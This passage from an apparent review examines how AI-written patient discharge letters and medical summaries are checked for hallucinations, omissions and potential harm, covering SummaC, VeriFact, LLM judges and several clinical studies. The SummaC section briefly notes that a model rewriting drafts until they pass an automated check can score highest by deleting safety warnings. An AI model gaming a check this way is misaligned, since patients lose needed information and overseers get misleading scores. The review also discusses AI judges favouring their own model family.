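The team's explanation is that authors add context and clarification for lay readers that a scientific summary doesn't need. An abstract about a prostate-cancer drug will not explain what the prostate is, so nothing in it supports a helpful sentence that does. This is very plausible, and such sentences are the true explanations in the table above. But the 40.6% combines them with any real mistakes, and the study gives no separate figure for either. Stenzl and colleagues call for a way to separate acceptable additions from unacceptable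 ones.

The human and model summaries also came from different datasets. The human-written ones covered papers in the PLOS journals and *eLife* whose titles or abstracts contained the words "cancer" and "patient", so the two sets differ in intended reader and subject matter as well as in writer. The comparison also puts the human writers at a disadvantage, because they summarized whole papers but the panel checked their summaries against only the title and abstract. A true detail from the results section would count as a hallucination, much as a true detail from the bedside does in a MIMIC summary.

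A study comparing how much false content models and people add to lay texts would need to have models and people summarize the same papers for the same readers, and to check the summaries against the full papers. The 40.6% and 9.6% figures do not show that a hospital's letters would be safer if a model wrote them.

### Small models on Spanish medical reports

*Benchmark of small language models for plain-language simplification in Spanish clinical texts* (Martínez, Sánchez-Gómez and Moreno, *Scientific Reports*, 2026) is closer to the hospital's task. According to the Universidad Carlos III de Madrid's November announcement, *Nuevas herramientas de IA para simplificar informes médicos y mejorar la comunicación*, the university's team used 50 medical reports based on clinical cases from the Andalusian Society of Family and Community Medicine. Experts in cognitive accessibility wrote three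 plain-language versions of each report under the international standard ISO 24495-1. The team used the reports and the 150 versions to both train and evaluate the models.

The six models had between one and seven billion parameters, small enough for a hospital to run on its own equipment. They were two sizes each of Meta's Llama 3.2 and Salamandra, plus RigoChat-v2 and Medical-mT5. The researchers measured simplification, similarity of meaning, factual consistency, readability and environmental impact. The three-billion-parameter Llama had the best balance overall, while RigoChat-v2 did best on output quality and readability.

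All four model families made three types of error:

- Oversimplification removed clinical details that the patient needs to know.
- Clinical hallucinations invented data or altered what was in the original report.
- Incoherence produced fragmented sentences or jumps that made the text hard to follow.

The second type of error includes both invented and changed facts. Oversimplification mainly omits information, but it can also make the remaining text misleading, as when "probably" disappears from the sentence about the lung nodule. In Healthcare in Europe's *AI tools to simplify medical reports for patients* (2026), Martínez says that these errors make human oversight "essential". UC3M's announcement does not report how often each error occurred, and the results do not apply to much larger commercial models.

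Readers notice errors more easily in incoherent text than in fluent text. *Lessons from the TREC Plain Language Adaptation of Biomedical Abstracts (PLABA) track* (2025), on a competition to rewrite medical abstracts for the public, notes that older rule-based programs wrote ungrammatical sentences but kept the facts accurate, while language models tend to write grammatical sentences but get facts wrong. Even when the models had only one line to rewrite, they sometimes produced large and convincing hallucinations.

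### Checking with an entailment model

An entailment model takes two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and estimates the probabilities that the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither. Researchers had mostly trained such models on pairs of single sentences, and the models did badly on whole documents. In one of Laban and colleagues' examples, a model gave a 0.91 probability that a document implied a summary, although nothing in the document supported the summary's last sentence.

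SummaC gets around this by comparing sentences. In its simplest version it does the following:

1. It splits the source and the summary into sentences and runs the entailment model on every pair.
2. For each summary sentence, it keeps the highest probability that any one source sentence implies it.
3. It averages these values over the summary.

In the same example, the three summary sentences get 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04, so the score is 0.67 and the low value identifies the unsupported sentence. A trained version, which uses the whole spread of probabilities instead of only the highest, reached a balanced accuracy of 74.4% on six collections of human-checked news summaries. Balanced accuracy averages the shares of consistent and inconsistent summaries that a method classifies correctly, so guessing gives 50%. The result was five points better than earlier methods in 2021, but the method still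 misjudged roughly one summary in four, and the test included no clinical text.

SummaC's method has three weaknesses. It averages the scores of all the sentences, so one false sentence in a 40-sentence letter lowers the score by about 0.025 at most. A statement that combines two parts of the record, such as "we replaced your warfarin with apixaban", may score low because no single source sentence implies all of it. And because SummaC keeps only the best match for each sentence, an outdated sentence in the record can support a dangerous one in the letter. If the admission note reads "Continue warfarin" and a later note reads "Stop warfarin", "Keep taking warfarin" still gets a high score from the admission note.

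Piya and Beheshti's system runs an entailment check on each sentence as it drafts a summary for clinicians, and rewrites only the sentences that fail. It also measures how much of the model's attention, its internal weighting of earlier words, goes to the source while the model writes each sentence. Attention alone cannot show that a sentence is correct, as Piya and Beheshti acknowledge, because a model can attend closely to "warfarin" in the record and still get the instruction backwards.

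### VeriFact, fact by fact

VeriFact, a system by Chung and colleagues, can search a patient's whole record. Llama 3.1 70B breaks the text being checked into single claims and the clinical notes into facts. For each claim, a search program finds up to 50 relevant facts, and Llama then labels the claim "Supported", "Not Supported" or "Not Addressed" and gives a short explanation. "Not Supported" covers contradictions and partial support, and "Not Addressed" means the record does not mention the matter.

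The generated summary for one test patient, a 77-year-old man with a bile duct infection, stated that he had needed a breathing tube because of worsening septic shock. VeriFact retrieved several notes in which nurses had recorded that the tube was for a procedure, and marked the claim "Not Supported". It marked 27 of the summary's 30 claims as supported.

These labels fit three of the four kinds of unsupported statement reasonably well. An invented allergy would be "Not Addressed", and a reversed drug instruction or an overconfident "harmless" would be "Not Supported". But the fourth kind, a helpful explanation such as "Apixaban is a blood thinner", would probably also be "Not Addressed", like the invented allergy. Chung and colleagues tested VeriFact only on hospital-course summaries for clinicians, which need few such explanations. In a patient's letter, a reviewer might have to dismiss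 a flag on every one.

Instructions are also hard to check against the record. A patient's letter consists largely of commands, which Chung and colleagues do not treat as checkable claims because they are neither true nor false. "Take one apixaban tablet twice a day" has to become "The hospital prescribed one apixaban tablet twice a day" before a program can compare it with the record. Using a language model to extract the claims mostly solved this problem for doctors' summaries, reducing the share of uncheckable statements from 19.8% to 0.4%. However, the extraction can introduce mistakes. Llama extracted the claim that a heart ultrasound had ruled out an infection around the eyes, because the original sentence listed several tests and their findings.

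#### Agreement with clinicians

To measure VeriFact's accuracy, 25 clinicians labelled 13,290 statements, with three clinicians judging each one. This took 1,618 hours, or about two and a half minutes per judgement. The majority vote served as the correct answer, with further discussion of hard cases.

On summaries written by Llama, VeriFact agreed with the clinicians on 92.7% of whole sentences and 88.8% of single claims. Clinicians agreed with one another less often on the sentences (84.7%) and about equally often on the claims. On doctors' summaries, which contain more facts from outside the notes, VeriFact agreed with the clinicians only about 79% of the time, even when the two negative labels counted as one. Chung and colleagues expect its performance to drop towards that level if clinicians edit a draft and add things they know, so VeriFact is probably most reliable before clinician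 sign-off.

The high agreement comes mainly from statements that the record supports, which are the large majority. Where at least one clinician had chosen "Not Supported", the clinicians agreed only 31% to 34% of the time. Agreement was bound to be lower for these statements because they were selected for having at least one objection. Gwet's AC1, which corrects for chance, was also only 0.00 to 0.09 for them, close to no agreement beyond chance. The clinicians' labels are therefore least reliable for the statements that a safety check is meant to find.

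VeriFact uses only open models, so it can run inside a hospital. Chung and colleagues ran it on one machine with four data-centre graphics cards, which costs far less than 1,618 clinician hours. But it treats everything in the record as true, and doctors sometimes copy old errors from note to note. Its accuracy was the same whether the retrieved facts were ordered by time or by relevance, and Chung and colleagues infer that the judge made little use of timing. This matters for medicines, because what the patient should take depends on the latest note.

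### Language models as judges

In its final step, VeriFact uses a language model as a judge, as FairSumEval does. The performance of such judges varies greatly with the task and the model. Hegselmann and colleagues asked GPT-4 to find the passages that their students had marked in model-written summaries. It found about one in five of them, and the students had marked only 13% of the passages it flagged. GPT-4 still did much better than a program that looked for medical terms missing from the record. GPT-4 is now an old model, and its task was harder than VeriFact's because it had to pick out the exact passages.

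Stenzl and colleagues compared the verdicts of a panel of five models from different companies with those of human experts on several hundred facts. They measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. When at least four of the five models had to accept a fact, the panel's kappa with the experts was 0.67. Kappa was 0.43 among the experts themselves and 0.40 for the individual models. Voting seems to cancel out some of the individual errors. The published rates of 40.6% and 9.6% come from a looser rule that accepted a fact with three votes, so the four-vote rule, which matched the experts best, would have flagged more facts in both groups.

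In another test, GPT-4o altered 1,076 facts at three levels of severity. The judges rejected most outright contradictions but were more likely to accept subtle changes. This matters for patients because a wrong dose can be a subtle change to a text.

A panel of models costs more to run than a single judge. Using five models to check 19,646 facts against their sources took about 98,000 judgements for 226 summaries. Stenzl and colleagues describe the expense as substantial and suggest finding a way to decide which summaries need the full panel.

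#### Preference for a model's own family

An AI judge may favour text from its own model family. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own output higher than a neutral judge would, while Llama 3 8B scored its own lower. GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models from the same company. *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (2025), which tested summarization specifically, found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet overrated its own summaries and Llama 3.1 70B underrated its own.

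By contrast, *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) found no self-preference, but only one of its judges, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, scored its own summaries, and the design could have missed a modest effect. The judges disagreed widely for other reasons. GPT-4o-mini rated the summaries of one Chinese model, Qwen3-235B, 13 to 16 points above the consensus, while GPT-OSS rated them 10 to 15 points below it. The choice of judge can therefore change a ranking even without self-preference.

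Researchers have proposed several reasons why AI judges may be too lenient toward AI-written text. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, cites evidence that models can recognize their own writing and prefer text whose wording is predictable to them. It also cites a 2026 study in which clinical judges favoured AI-written answers over human ones, partly because of length and style. A judge may also share the writer's mistakes. If both models come from one family and misread an abbreviation in the same way, the judge will approve the writer's error.

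In the oncology study, all five judges were among the ten models that wrote the scientific summaries, and the other five models came from the same companies as the judges. Some of the gap between 9.6% and 40.6% may therefore reflect the judges' preference for machine-written text, although the comparison of the panel with human experts is somewhat reassuring. A similar bias may affect VeriFact's tests, in which a single model wrote the summaries, split them into claims and judged them.

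McKinney and colleagues recommend using a judge from a different model family than the models under test and keeping the same version throughout a study. They also advise having people review a sample of its verdicts and comparing how often the reviewers agree with the judge to how often they agree with each other. For discharge summaries, the sample should include many statements the judge approved, because a missed error does more harm than a false alarm.

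### A perfect score with a drug missing

All of these checks start from the generated text, so they cannot find omissions, a limit that Chung and colleagues acknowledge for VeriFact. In Laban and colleagues' example, deleting the unsupported sentence correctly raises the SummaC score from 0.67 to 0.985, but deleting a useful sentence can also raise the score. Suppose the record states that the hospital stopped warfarin and started one apixaban tablet twice a day, but does not mention the warning about blood in the urine. The table uses invented probabilities of 0.98 for a sentence that the record implies, 0.05 for one that it does not mention and 0.02 for one that it contradicts.

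| Text | Sentence values | SummaC score |
|---|---|---|
| A: correct | 0.98, 0.98, 0.05 | 0.67 |
| B: patient takes both drugs | 0.02, 0.98, 0.05 | 0.35 |
| C: patient takes neither drug | 0.98, 0.05 | 0.52 |
| A without the bleeding warning | 0.98, 0.98 | 0.98 |
| "Stop taking warfarin." and nothing else | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The check correctly ranks B last, which no readability formula or overlap score did. But it deducts points from the correct instruction for its safety warning, and it gives the top score to the three-word text, which leaves the patient with no blood thinner. If a hospital asks a model to rewrite its drafts until they pass such a check, the easiest way to pass is to delete whatever the check flags.

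Laban and colleagues describe methods that work in the other direction, generating questions from the source document and testing whether the summary answers them, so a missing fact lowers the score. This helps only partly, because such a method would lower C's score for omitting apixaban but, like a comparison with the doctor's summary, would also lower it for omitting a routine potassium result.

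## Missing information

Information missing from a discharge summary counts as an omission only if the patient needs it. Every summary leaves out part of the record, so reviewers have to decide what it should contain before they can count omissions. Researchers make that decision in different ways, so a summary can meet one standard for completeness and still be judged dangerous under another.

### Four yardsticks

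Version C of the blood-thinner instruction tells the patient to stop warfarin and to call about blood in the urine. Suppose the record also mentions the new prescription for apixaban, a kidney blood test due in two weeks, a normal potassium result and the name of the discharging doctor. The table shows which of these count as missing when version C is compared with the whole record, the list of required elements from the NYU Langone study, version A as the reference, or what the patient needs to act safely.

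| Fact missing from version C | Whole record | NYU list | Reference (version A) | Needed to act safely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apixaban, twice a day | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Kidney blood test in two weeks | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Normal potassium result | Yes | No | No | No |
| Name of the discharging doctor | Yes | Yes | No | No |

The NYU list has no entry for medicines because that hospital puts them in separate instructions. Only the last column fits the definition of an omission. It is also the hardest to fill in because it requires clinical judgement about the individual patient.

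Clinicians often differ in that judgement. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that looks for omissions in hospital-course summaries for clinicians. It uses a model trained on 5,000 admissions to predict which sentences in the notes a doctor would carry over into the summary. A language model then checks which of the 100 sentences with the highest predictions are not covered by the summary being tested.

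Two clinicians independently reviewed the program's ten leading candidate omissions for each of 25 summaries by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. At least one clinician confirmed 141 of the 250 candidates as meaningful omissions, but both confirmed only 71. They agreed on at least one omission in 24 of the 25 summaries, so omissions were common even if their exact number is uncertain. The check costs at most 13 cents and takes about 20 seconds per summary. Nobody searched the full records for omissions that the program had missed. The program also learned what matters from texts that doctors wrote for doctors, so it would need different examples for patients' letters.

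The source record can also be incomplete, and a model that rewrites it faithfully passes on its gaps as well as its mistakes. In *CareTransition-Audit*, Dasula, Desikan and colleagues (2026) turned a guide to writing discharge summaries into 46 questions, such as whether the summary gives the reason for a change of medicine. A clinician applied them to 50 discharge summaries from MIMIC-IV and found that the summaries contained 79% of the items on average. Eleven language models did the same audit, and all found fewer items, between 55% and 74%. The best models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, agreed only moderately with the clinician (kappa of about 0.5).

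### GPT-4 at NYU Langone

Zaretsky and colleagues combined a list of required elements with an open judgement of accuracy. They randomly selected 50 discharges from the general internal medicine service in June 2023. With advice from the hospital's patient and family council, they chose eight elements that every patient version should contain, including the history of the illness, the procedures and the name of the discharging doctor. GPT-4 rewrote the summaries in July and August 2023, and the scores for form improved greatly.

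| Average per summary | Original | GPT-4 version |
|---|---|---|
| Length in words | 1,520 | 338 |
| Flesch-Kincaid grade | 11.0 | 6.2 |
| Flesch Reading Ease (higher is easier) | 35.5 | 69.5 |
| PEMAT understandability | 13% | 81% |

Twenty-five resident physicians then compared the new versions with the originals. Two residents reviewed each text, for a total of 100 reviews. They rated accuracy from 1 to 6 and marked which of the eight elements were present. If they found any inaccuracy, they also judged whether it raised a safety concern.

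Only 54 of the 100 reviews gave full marks for accuracy, and 18 raised a safety concern, but only one judged a text more incorrect than correct. All the elements were present in 56 reviews, while 26 found one element incomplete and 18 found two or more. Procedures were the most likely to be incomplete. Of the 43 reviews that noted a procedure in the original, 17 found the patient's version incomplete on it. The history of the illness was incomplete in 25 of the 100 reviews.

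The two doctors reviewing each text agreed on whether it deserved full marks only 48% of the time, about as often as they would have by chance. Combining this rate with the total of 54 full marks shows that both reviewers gave full marks to 14 of the 50 texts (28%), neither did for 10, and they split over the other 26. They agreed much more often, 88% of the time, on which elements were present, because it is easier to check a text against a list than to judge it as a whole. But checking against a list finds only the omissions its makers thought of, and this list did not cover medicines or appointments.

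Of the 46 reviews that reported an inaccuracy, 24 described an omission, 4 a hallucination and 18 something else. One reviewer noted that a text left out nausea and vomiting as part of the reason for admission, as well as two nonspecific scan findings. The team had removed the section on diagnostic studies before giving the summaries to GPT-4, so the model may not have had those findings. If so, the reviewer counted findings the team had deliberately removed as an omission. One of the other 18 reviews concerned a text that mentioned "water pills for heart problems", which could suggest heart failure to a patient who was only resuming tablets from home.

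Omissions are also more common than unsupported statements in summaries for clinicians, though the gap varies. Lin and colleagues cite one study in which clinicians flagged 46 omissions and 5 hallucinations in 147 AI-generated chart summaries, and another in which 47% of GPT-4's emergency-department summaries had omissions and 42% had hallucinations.

### Did the prompt cause the omissions?

Zaretsky and colleagues think their prompt, which they had optimised for readability and understandability, was a major source of the omissions. Short sentences and a one-page limit leave little room for a complicated illness. This is plausible, and version C showed how leaving out a drug can improve a grade level. But the study tested only one prompt, so it cannot show what a different one would have done. If the page limit caused the losses, longer originals should have lost more. The team found no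 association between the length of the original and accuracy, which counts slightly against the explanation, but with 50 summaries and such poor agreement on accuracy, they could easily have missed a real one.

A direct test would have one model rewrite the same discharge summaries under four prompts: one with both the page limit and the sixth-grade target, one with only the page limit, one with only the grade target, and one with neither. Before seeing any output, clinicians would list the facts that each patient needs. Reviewers who did not know which prompt had produced a text would count how many of those facts it contained. If the texts included more of the facts without the page limit while the reading grade stayed at six, length would be the cause. If they included more only when the grade target was removed, the cause would be simple wording. If facts were missing under all four prompts,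 that would suggest that the model had failed to identify them as important, and a looser limit would not help.

Several other studies cover parts of this test.

### What GPT-4 left out in Tübingen

Eisinger, Holderried and colleagues (2025), in *What's Going On With Me*, report a study that came close to using the patient's needs as its standard. Doctors at the University of Tübingen wrote three fictional German discharge letters, for patients with high blood pressure, type 2 diabetes and diabetic kidney disease, after first deciding what each patient had to learn. Each letter contained 12 pieces of safety-related content on medicines, complications, lifestyle and organisation. Each piece had two learning objectives, a fact to remember and the reason behind it, which made 24 objectives per letter and 72 in all. For example, the patient with kidney disease should know to avoid ibuprofen and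 similar painkillers, and should understand that they can damage the kidneys.

In December 2023, GPT-4 wrote five patient versions of each letter, 15 in total. Two of the doctors rated whether each version covered each objective fully, partly or not at all. The overall rating for an objective was the one it received in at least three of the five versions.

| Coverage in most versions | Objectives |
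|---|---|
| Full | 56 (78%) |
| Partial | 5 (7%) |
| None | 11 (15%) |

None of the 15 letters covered everything. Of the 11 missing objectives, nine were reasons and two were facts, so GPT-4 omitted a quarter of the reasons but about one in 18 facts. Six of the 11 concerned preventing complications, such as those caused by interactions between food and medicines. The letters more often included lifestyle advice and arrangements such as regular check-ups.

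Patients use the reasons for instructions to deal with situations that the letter does not mention. Someone told only to avoid ibuprofen may take naproxen, a painkiller of the same type, but would have a reason to ask first if they knew that such drugs harm the kidneys. A partly covered objective can also lead a patient to take an unsafe drug. The raters gave only partial credit to a sentence about avoiding anti-inflammatory painkillers because it did not name ibuprofen, and many people would not recognise ibuprofen from that description.

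Lack of space probably does not explain these losses. The new letters had a median of 56 sentences of about 15 words, while the originals averaged 91 much shorter ones, so the total lengths were probably similar. GPT-4 also had room to repeat a fact in 24% of the new sentences and, by a separate count, to add information of its own to 24%. One step in the prompt asked it to pick out the reasons for changes in behaviour, yet it omitted these reasons more often than anything else. The team suspects that the model has trouble with content that depends on several linked conditions. It suggests prompting the model to work through such content step by step, but has not tested this.

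Omitting a detail can also make a statement false. One original letter reported that an ultrasound of the pancreas showed no sign of a mass, but GPT-4's version for the patient stated that the pancreas had no issues. Of the 787 sentences that the raters judged either medically correct or incorrect, 31 (3.9%) were incorrect. In 22 of the 31, the information came from GPT-4 and not from the letter.

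The study's main weakness is that the letters were invented, and real records are messier. The study also counts a warning as covered if it appears in three of five versions of a letter. This overstates the model's performance, because each patient gets only one letter, and the warning could be missing from it.

### Children's discharge instructions in English and Spanish

*Completeness and readability of GPT-4-generated multilingual discharge instructions* (Gimeno, Krause and colleagues, 2024) evaluates instructions that GPT-4 wrote in June 2023 for parents whose children had been treated for one of six common problems, such as fever, asthma or a minor head injury. The prompt contained the diagnosis, the language, a fifth- or eighth-grade reading level and a 500-word limit, but nothing about an individual child, so there was no patient record to check for omissions. The team instead checked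 for five required items per problem, the ones ranked highest when 37 clinicians voted in an earlier study on what parents need to hear.

GPT-4 wrote five versions for every combination, 120 texts in all. On average, the texts contained 57% of the items.

| Share of required items included | Fifth-grade prompt | Eighth-grade prompt | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 60% | 63% | 62% |
| Spanish | 51% | 55% | 53% |
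| Both | 55% | 59% | 57% |

The English texts were significantly more complete than the Spanish ones. The difference in completeness between the reading levels was small and not significant, which suggests that simpler wording alone causes little loss of content. This is a weak test, though, because the texts meant for fifth grade scored at about grade seven and those meant for eighth grade at about grade eight or nine.

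None of the vomiting instructions mentioned green vomit, which in a child can be a sign of a blocked bowel. None of the fever instructions explained that medicine can lower a temperature but does not stop it from coming back, which a worried parent would want to know.

The list is debatable. The 37 clinicians' support for individual items ranged from 51% to 100%, so some would have accepted leaving a few out. The two raters also agreed poorly at first, with kappas from 0.05 to 0.68, so the team had to write extra scoring rules with help from a third, nonclinical author. Human-written instructions are incomplete too. *Evaluating the quality and equity of patient hospital discharge instructions* scored existing hospital instructions at about 71% on a quality checklist and about 52% on self-care, but it used a different checklist, so these scores don't show whether human or AI instructions are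 more complete.

When Gimeno and colleagues repeated the prompt for one of the conditions and named the required items in it, the texts in both languages included them, so GPT-4 was able to express them in simple language. Naming the items helps with standard advice that is the same for every child with a head injury. It helps less with an adult's complicated hospital stay, because somebody first has to work out which items belong in that patient's prompt. A hospital could perhaps fill in part of the list from its medication orders and appointment system.

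### Brevity and completeness

Longer texts tend to be more complete, but it is hard to separate the effect of length from other differences between the texts. In the German cardiology study by Rust and colleagues, doctors rated the longer, section-by-section versions complete more often, a difference just short of statistical significance (p = 0.055). Only the shorter, whole-text versions left out dosages, which the team called perhaps the most critical problem. The longer versions also had better reading scores, so GPT-4o did not have to drop doses to write plainly. It may have kept more in the longer versions because it had only one section at a time to process.

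Reimann, Haug and colleagues (2026), in *Patient-Friendly Simplifications of Outpatient Reports Using Large Language Models via Few-Shot Prompting*, compared simplified versions of 64 German reports written by Google's Gemma 3 27B and by two doctors. The reports came from a clinic for older people at risk of falls. Gemma's versions averaged 1,523 characters and the doctors' 2,510, and both expert reviewers rated the doctors' versions more complete. But the 64 older people who acted as patient representatives preferred Gemma's, giving them an average of 17.3 points out of 20 against 15.0. Their questionnaire covered clarity, tone and content but had no question on completeness. The experts' completeness ratings rose with length, with correlations of 0.25 and 0.29. The team's regression estimates were too imprecise to separate the effect of length from that of authorship.

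These preferences show why patient satisfaction can be a misleading measure. People like a short, clear letter, and they cannot tell when a sentence about their tablets is missing. Total scores can hide the same problem, because points for conciseness can offset points lost for missing information, even though brevity does not make up for a missing dose. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* (2026) compared summaries written for clinicians at a Dutch hospital. Those from a tool in the hospital's record system averaged 124 words, and those by doctors averaged 204. The tool's summaries were less complete and more concise, and both kinds had a median total of 14 points.

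Other results suggest that short texts need not be incomplete. *How well do large language models answer postoperative lumbar fusion questions* (2026) tested answers to patients' questions after back surgery. Gemini's answers were the easiest to read but less complete than those of ChatGPT and Claude. ChatGPT's answers averaged 294 words and were as complete as Claude's, which averaged 462. Across all 90 answers, neither longer answers nor those that scored as harder to read were more complete. In *Improving Large Language Models’ Summarization Accuracy by Adding Highlights to Discharge Notes*, marking the key points in the notes, together with a better prompt, made the models' summaries more complete.

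Length limits probably cause some omissions, but these studies suggest that the larger problem is prompts that don't specify what to include. GPT-4 left out information in Tübingen despite having room for it, but included such information in the children's instructions once the prompt asked for it. A hospital should therefore decide what a letter must contain before setting a length limit. Most of these studies used models from 2023 and 2024, and current models may be better at choosing what to include without being told.

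### The original as a safety net

Zaretsky and colleagues consider omissions less risky in practice than hallucinations, because patients can also see the original summary, which still contains any missing information. The argument has some force if patients get the new text in addition to the usual documents. According to CenterWatch's *Using Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI) to Create Patient-Friendly Discharge Summaries*, they did in NYU Langone's follow-up trial, completed by June 2025. NYU's patients also get separate instructions on what to do next, which probably protect them better than the original summary does.

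The original discharge summary protects a patient from omissions in the AI version only if the patient reads and understands it. At NYU, the originals averaged 1,520 words at an eleventh-grade reading level and scored 13% for understandability. These figures were the reason for writing a new version, so patients probably can't rely on the original for the missing information.

Estimates of how many patients read their notes vary widely. *Insights and Trends in Open Note Access* reports that at one institution, only 13.1% of the 35,273 people registered on the patient portal had opened their outpatient notes. Rethinking Clinical Trials, a website on clinical research, reports that 71% of patients say they go online to read documents from their visits, particularly discharge summaries. The first figure comes from portal records and the second from patients' own reports, and they cover different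 kinds of notes. Patients may also open a note without understanding it. Holderried, Sonanini and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of GPT-4–Generated Discharge Letters on Patients’ Medical Comprehension*, start from the problem that patients often struggle with standard letters. In *Comprehension of an artificial intelligence-generated discharge letter versus a traditional discharge letter* (2026), even medical and nursing students understood less of a conventional letter than of a GPT-4 version.

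Even patients who could follow the original would have no reason to check it after reading Version C, since "Stop taking warfarin" is a clear and complete sentence. A false statement is easier to catch, because a patient who reads both documents may notice that they disagree. The original is therefore a better safeguard against hallucinations than against omissions, but the NYU argument depends on the reverse. The team's reviews do not support the ranking either. Only one of the four hallucinations raised a safety concern, so the other 17 concerns came from omissions and from the group of other inaccuracies.

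The original document is least useful as a backup for patients who do not read English. In the study of existing discharge instructions, only 8 of 100 patients who preferred another language received instructions in it. If a patient who does not read English gets a short Spanish letter and an English original, they cannot read a warning that appears only in the original.

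## From error to harm

Reviewers at NYU reported inaccuracies in 46 of their 100 reviews but raised a safety concern in only 18, since many errors cannot hurt anyone. Unlike an error count, a rating of potential harm distinguishes these errors from harmful ones, because reviewers estimate how likely an error is to hurt a patient who relies on the text and how severe the harm could be.

### Severity and likelihood

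Suppose two letters about the change from warfarin to apixaban each have an error count of one. The first gives the wrong day of admission, which will hurt nobody. The second, version B, tells the patient to keep taking warfarin as well as apixaban, which could cause a fatal bleed.

The same error can be more or less dangerous, depending on how likely the patient is to act on it before someone corrects it and how likely that is to cause an injury. Suppose that 60% of patients with warfarin left at home would follow version B, and that 5% of those would bleed seriously. Then 3 patients in 100 would bleed seriously. If the ward had taken the old tablets away and only 4% found some to take, the figure would be 1 in 500. These figures are invented, but they show why a reviewer needs to know the patient's circumstances as well as the text.

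Potential harm also differs from observed injury, which is harm that has happened to a patient. A pharmacist may catch a dangerous mistake in a letter before it injures anyone, and a patient may take the wrong tablets even when the letter has no errors.

Few researchers have assessed harm. According to the reporting checklist *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* (2026), Bednarczyk and colleagues reviewed 30 studies of medical summarization and found only one that analysed the risks to patient safety. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) propose a way to assess harm from summaries of medical consultations in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*. Their framework has a taxonomy of model errors, a procedure for comparing successive versions of a system, and a separate clinical safety framework for evaluating harms. Classifying errors separately from harms is sensible, because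 leaving out a fact can do more harm than inventing one.

### A scale from no harm to death

Two studies at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) used a scale from the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality that grades actual harm. The researchers reworded it to grade potential harm.

| Score | Potential for |
|---|---|
| 0 | No harm |
| 1 | Emotional distress or inconvenience, such as mild, passing anxiety or pain |
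| 2 | Additional treatment |
| 3 | Temporary harm |
| 4 | Permanent harm, including greater susceptibility to disease |
| 5 | Lifelong injury or disfigurement |
| 6 | Severe permanent harm |
| 7 | Death |

The scale grades severity and has no separate rating for likelihood. One reviewer might give Version B a 7 because it could kill the patient, while another might give it a 3 because they think death is unlikely. Levels 4 and 5 also overlap, since both cover lifelong injury.

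An average on this scale can hide rare, severe errors. If 98 of 100 errors score 0 and two score 7, the average is 0.14. If all 100 score 1 (mild anxiety), the average is 1. The first set is surely worse for patients, despite its lower average.

*Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Williams, Bains and colleagues, 2025) applied the scale to summaries for clinicians. The June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 summarized the notes on 100 visits to UCSF's emergency department. Pairs of emergency residents looked for errors, and one senior physician then scored every error in GPT-4's summaries for potential harm.

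Only 33% of GPT-4's summaries were free of errors, but the errors had an average harm score of 0.57. Inaccuracies averaged 0.70, omissions 0.67 and hallucinations 0.42. Three errors scored 4 or more. Two were omissions, which left out a patient's eye pressure reading and the fact that staff had activated the emergency response for a suspected stroke. The third, which scored 6, was an invented diagnosis of vertigo "likely due to a stroke" in a patient who had a migraine.

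That invented stroke may be a product of the research data. The privacy software had removed part of the note, and GPT-4 filled the gap. It did the same in 15 of its 48 hallucinations, so a hospital using complete notes might see fewer. The study included no physician-written summaries, so it cannot show whether 0.57 is better or worse than usual practice.

### GPT-3.5 and instructions for patients

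Stanceski, Zhong and colleagues (2024) carried out the main study of harm in texts for patients, *The quality and safety of using generative AI to produce patient-centred discharge instructions*. They used a July 2023 version of GPT-3.5 to write instructions on medicines and follow-up actions, such as appointments and tests, from 100 finished discharge summaries in MIMIC-IV. The summaries had a median length of 1,506 words and the instructions 267.

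Two investigators with qualifications in medicine or pharmacy independently compared each text with its source and noted any potential safety issues. The whole group then discussed the notes and decided how severe each issue was and where it came from.

The second decision separated the model's own errors from faults already in the doctor's summary. In one clear case of model error, the summary prescribed one 400 mg tablet of carbamazepine, an epilepsy drug, twice a day, but GPT-3.5 wrote instructions to take two tablets twice a day. MIMIC's redactions made some summaries ambiguous, which occasionally made the instructions harder to evaluate.

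| Finding | Texts out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Included every medicine in the source | 90 |
| Added a medicine | 3 |
| Included every follow-up action in the source | 50 |
| Added a follow-up action | 42 |
| Had a potentially harmful issue attributable to the tool | 18 |
| Had a less severe issue, unlikely to cause harm | 28 |

The 18 texts with potentially harmful issues included six with hallucinations and three with new medicines, so at least nine had neither. A check for invented content alone would have missed many of the 18. The team's other categories were missing instructions, changed doses or routes, and hospital-only drugs listed in the instructions for home.

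An error count would have flagged every addition alike, including many that the investigators did not consider dangerous. GPT-3.5 added follow-up actions to 42 texts, but only six texts had a hallucination that counted as potentially harmful.

With 100 texts, the 18% figure has a 95% confidence interval of about 12% to 27%. The team found no evidence that safety issues varied with the patient's age, gender, number of medicines or type of hospital service, but 18 cases are too few to rule out such differences. A patient taking 15 medicines may still be at more risk from a bad letter than a patient taking two.

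Nobody wrote instructions by hand for the same 100 patients, so the 18% can't be compared with a human error rate. GPT-3.5 is also several generations behind the models that hospitals can now buy. The figure describes one old model with one prompt, and the team's method for reaching it will be useful for longer.

### Are doctors' own summaries safer?

Researchers have compared the potential harm of AI and human writing mainly in summaries for clinicians. *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025) covers 100 stays of three to six days in UCSF's hospital medicine service. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the narrative part of each summary from the notes, and 22 physicians compared it with the doctor's original version without knowing which was which.

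Fourteen of the 22 reviewers were hospital physicians, who also looked for errors. Two of them checked each narrative, whether a doctor or the model had written it, against all the earlier notes from the stay. They scored each error for potential harm, then the narrative as a whole.

| Average | Physicians | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Errors per narrative | 1.82 | 2.91 |
| Omissions per narrative | 0.86 | 1.75 |
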